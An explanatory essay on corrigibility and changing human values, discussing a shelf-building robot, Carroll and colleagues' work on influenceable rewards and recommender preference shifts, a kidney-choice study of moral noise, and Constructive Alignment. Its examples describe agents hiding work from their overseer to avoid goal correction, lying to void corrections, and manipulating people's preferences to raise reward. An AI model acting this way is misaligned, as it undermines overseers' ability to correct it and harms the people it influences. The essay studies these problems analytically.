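Suppose a robot is putting up shelves, and its owner can replace its goal partway through. The robot will score 10 if it keeps its original goal, and 4, measured by the new goal, if she replaces it. If it works where she can see it, there is an even chance that she notices a problem and replaces the goal. If it shuts the door, the chance falls to one in ten. The robot's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if it works in view and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 if it works behind the door, so it shuts the door.

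The process would be unriggable if the person overseeing the agent were equally likely to step in whatever the agent did. But people want to be able to correct an agent because they may dislike what it does, so their corrections have to depend on its behaviour. That dependence gives the agent a way to influence its goal.

The robot has no reason to shut the door if it treats her correction only as evidence of what she wanted before it started. This approach is enough when the robot has misunderstood her, but not when the designers' definition is wrong, because the robot will stop deferring to her once it is fully updated. This approach also fails if she has changed her mind, since her new wish doesn't alter the old one. A robot with a counterfactual goal also ignores complaints she would never have made if it had done nothing. Agents that ignore future goal changes accept corrections but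 have no reason to seek them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. They don't construct one, but the shelf example shows how one might help. If shutting the door lowered the chance of a correction only from 50% to 49%, the robot would gain 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 by shutting it, and a small penalty would be enough to deter it. But this calculation covers only the door. A more capable robot could look for other ways to avoid correction, so a process that is almost unriggable for a weak agent may be very riggable for a strong one.

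### Deciding in advance which corrections count

A designer might try to get both benefits by writing a rule before the agent starts that determines which later corrections will count. Fixing the rule early achieves little by itself, because every learning process in the formal model is a rule fixed in advance, including the one under which the agent obeys whatever note it finds in the envelope in an hour. The agent's incentives depend on whether it can influence the conditions the rule depends on.

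A rule might count a correction only if the robot has not deceived its owner. The rule is meant to protect her, but it lets the robot veto her correction. The robot can tell her a trivial lie about the time before she speaks, which voids her correction and lets the robot keep the goal worth 10.

The designer could close this gap by adding a rule that, after any deception, the goal is whatever she would have said if the robot had been honest. The robot would then gain nothing by lying, but it could still influence her by choosing which true things to show her. If she extended the rule to cover every way the robot might affect her, it would become a counterfactual definition and would likewise ignore corrections prompted by the robot's own behaviour.

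Other conditions have similar problems. The robot can't move a fixed date for corrections, such as the first of January, but until then it can try to influence what they will be. The designer could instead give the power of correction to a panel that never sees the robot or anything it has done. Neither the timing nor the content of the panel's decisions would then depend on the robot. The panel could correct the goal after thinking harder about what people need, but it could not respond to the owner's ruined drawings. Its isolation would also weaken as the robot changed the world the panel's members live in.

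If a rule lets people respond to what the agent has done, the agent has some influence over their response. The rule can still be useful if it makes that influence harder to exert. Other people may have influence too, since a rule that protects the owner from her robot does not protect her from a relative who wants to control the robot.

### Whose judgement counts when people change

Corrections don't always repair mistakes. Someone's values may have changed since the designers wrote the definition, possibly because of the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of this. At each step $t$, the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each possible state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.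 The agent's action affects both the outside world, $s$, and the person's next state of mind:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Every $R_\theta$ can score any action at any time, even when the person is in a different state of mind, so the designer must choose whose judgement counts at each step.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 and 100, respectively. Each version of Bob scores every step this way, including steps at which he would be the other version.

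Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Never shows conspiracies | Always shows them | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Never |

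In the second row, the system accepts one bad score to make Bob easier to please. Over $H$ steps, always showing conspiracies scores $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing scores $10H$, so influencing Bob scores higher from three steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings where the change is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system that adds up momentary rewards will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

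The table seems to favour using Bob's initial values (the historical-fact approach) or his uninfluenced values (the counterfactual approach), but the two give different results if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. A system that serves his initial values will show him conspiracy theories for ever, and if he recovers by chance, it will turn him back. A system that serves his uninfluenced values will show him one more conspiracy theory, because he wants it at that moment, and then stop, because without the system he would have recovered by the next step.

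### What each objective gets wrong

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The agent can ignore every earlier objection if it wins approval at the end |
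| Initial reward | The person at the start | The agent entrenches old values, and may leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | The agent may be able to do little or nothing |
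| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Some harmful influence pays off immediately, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the agent at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

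Under simplifying assumptions, the objectives correspond roughly to existing designs. Carroll and colleagues place the fixed reward functions of Everitt and colleagues under initial reward, coherent extrapolated volition under privileged reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback under final or myopic reward.

The faults of initial reward matter most for goals defined by past facts. Such a goal removes the agent's reason to change the definition, but the agent may still have reasons to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An agent that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Using his uninfluenced values doesn't help, because without the agent he would not have become a poet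 and would still want the agent to push him into it.

An agent may also try to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game, where doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. At first the person only cares about serving dishes. If they put an onion in a pot, they will start to like handling onions and serve fewer dishes. A robot that acts on their initial preferences therefore blocks them from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would improve the team's score.

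Myopia has a different problem, because a system that optimizes only one step ahead ignores later losses. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users distrust later recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this problem, but longer horizons can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile.

### A recommender compared with uninfluenced preferences

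To judge a system by people's uninfluenced preferences, a designer has to estimate what those preferences would have been. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. Their ideal baseline was a user who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No data on such users exist, so the researchers approximated having no recommender with one that picks items at random.

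The simulated users' preferences could move around a circle, and all started near 130°. At each step, a user chose an item from a list and then shifted their preferences towards ones that would be easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. The researchers made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, especially around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

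Researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded interactions, each ten steps long, to model how users' preferences changed. The data contained only the recommended lists and the users' choices, but the researchers also supplied a model of how preferences lead to choices. The network could then predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that was not in the training data.

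The researchers trained some recommenders to maximise engagement alone, either one step at a time or over the whole interaction. They trained others to give equal weight to engagement, how much users would have liked the items under their initial preferences, and how much they would have liked them under the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Each figure is the total value of the chosen items under the preferences in that row.

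| Judged by | One step at a time, engagement only | Long-term, engagement only | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences with a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender that maximised engagement drove users into one small region. They valued what they chose there, but their initial or uninfluenced selves would have given it a slightly negative value. The recommender with all three scores kept users much closer to both baselines. Its engagement was about 30% lower, which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

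Training the recommenders on the neural network's predictions instead gave the same order. By the true preferences, the three scores came to 15.52 with the extra terms and 3.36 without them. The network estimated 15.15 and 7.17. Its estimate was nearly right for the safer recommender but more than twice the true figure for the one that moved users furthest, where a designer most needs an accurate warning.

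The study shows that a designer can estimate an uninfluenced baseline and train against it when the users are artificial and the rule connecting their preferences to their choices is known. It doesn't show that the users were better off, because the recommender had learned to maximise the same scores that improved. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. A random stream of content also shapes taste, so the baseline isn't neutral. Carroll and colleagues call shifts near the baseline "safe" because they trust that such shifts won't be particularly problematic, and they accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes.

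### Lock-in or manipulation

The worry about *value lock-in* is that an agent will preserve the errors of whatever date its designers chose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his present preferences. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. On a larger scale, an agent built in 1750 to serve its government's values might still be defending slavery today. Retraining the agent from time to time may not help, because someone whose values it has entrenched will ask it to keep serving those values.

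Others worry that if later values count at all, the agent has a reason to shape them. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction can do so more easily by soothing her worries about health than by continuing to encourage her. She ends up eating badly, but her values have changed, so she is sincerely content and won't make a complaint that would reveal the problem.

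But if Alice later asks for fast food unprompted, she may have thought it over and decided she had been too strict. An assistant that refuses both times protects her from temptation in one case but overrules her considered decision in the other. Both sides can therefore accept that only some changes should count, but they disagree about which mistake is worse and whether anyone can write a rule that tells the changes apart.

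Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule can distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in values using only the rewards and the possible transitions. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she is energised. The rewards and transitions are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system in Bob's case should leave him alone, but any objective based only on rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike. A designer has to add some account of what makes a change legitimate. Even Diana's case is open to dispute, since she might reasonably want to be left in peace.

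### Moral change and noise

Legitimate change is hard to identify even when no AI is trying to cause it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

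On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and each person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

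Some people came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think alignment methods should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but choices alone don't show the cause. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is morally irrelevant, or may just be tired of the survey.

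A designer who trusted only stable answers would favour people with the simplest views, because those who weighed more factors tended to be *less* consistent. The study covers hypothetical choices over two weeks, so it provides little evidence about how values change over decades. But it counts against defining a goal by what someone wanted at one moment, since they might have answered a hard case differently a few days later.

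### Reflection as a reply

Supporters of idealised reflection can answer both fears by defining the goal as what people would want after thinking carefully under good conditions. The agent couldn't influence that goal, and it could still include moral progress nobody has made yet.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify these ideal preferences. One way would be to correct people's actual feedback for bias, but nobody has the model of human error this requires. The other would be to put people into a state in which they make no errors. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, is omniscient and can perceive everything. Christiano's 2012 definition and QACI require less, only a hypothetical person with time to think, but the agent still has to predict that person's conclusions.

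Defining an AI's values by what people would conclude on reflection would still fix the starting point for that reflection. Suppose one person reflects from the values of 2026 and another from those of 2046. The choice of date does no harm if they reach the same conclusions, but if they don't, the designers have indirectly locked in the values of 2026.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect differences. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, it argues that people form their preferences by acting, dealing with others and even answering questions. For instance, they view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If so, the hypothetical room, its tools and the wording of the question all help produce the answer. People may also acquire some values only by living through something, however much they reflect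 beforehand.

The reflecting person could decide that the agent should listen to later generations. This would avoid locking in the person's own conclusions, and the person would have more time than the designers to decide how much openness to allow. But the agent would then have a reason to influence those later generations, unless the person had also worked out how to prevent this.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

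*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so it proposes limits on that influence. Changes in a person's values should remain coherent, be ones the person endorses on reflection, rest on sound beliefs, stay within bounds that prevent manipulation, and give the person more power over their life.

The proposal writes two of these limits as inequalities. For coherence, it distinguishes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. It adds up the disagreement between the layers over time and requires

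$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the disagreement at step $t$, given the person's situation and beliefs $s_t$, and $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight. Someone who takes a demanding job to support their family, and then never sees them, would have a high score. For reflective endorsement, the proposal limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when they look back from their final state, $\theta_T$.

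These two limits would not protect Bob, because a committed conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent, and at the end he endorses everything that happened to him. The endorsement test has the same weakness as the final-reward objective: the agent helps to create the person whose endorsement counts. The requirement of sound beliefs separates Bob, who believes falsehoods, from Diana, who has only gained some energy. It helps less with Derek, who may know exactly what a poet's life is like, want it anyway, and stop wanting it once he has it.

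The bound on manipulation has to cover such cases, and its designers would have to choose how much influence to allow. A tight bound would lead to the same caution that *Constructive Alignment* criticises in Carroll and colleagues' last objective, under which doing nothing always qualifies. If the bound were loose, an agent could use all the influence it was allowed to make whichever changes left people easiest to satisfy. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it doesn't specify how tight the bound should be.
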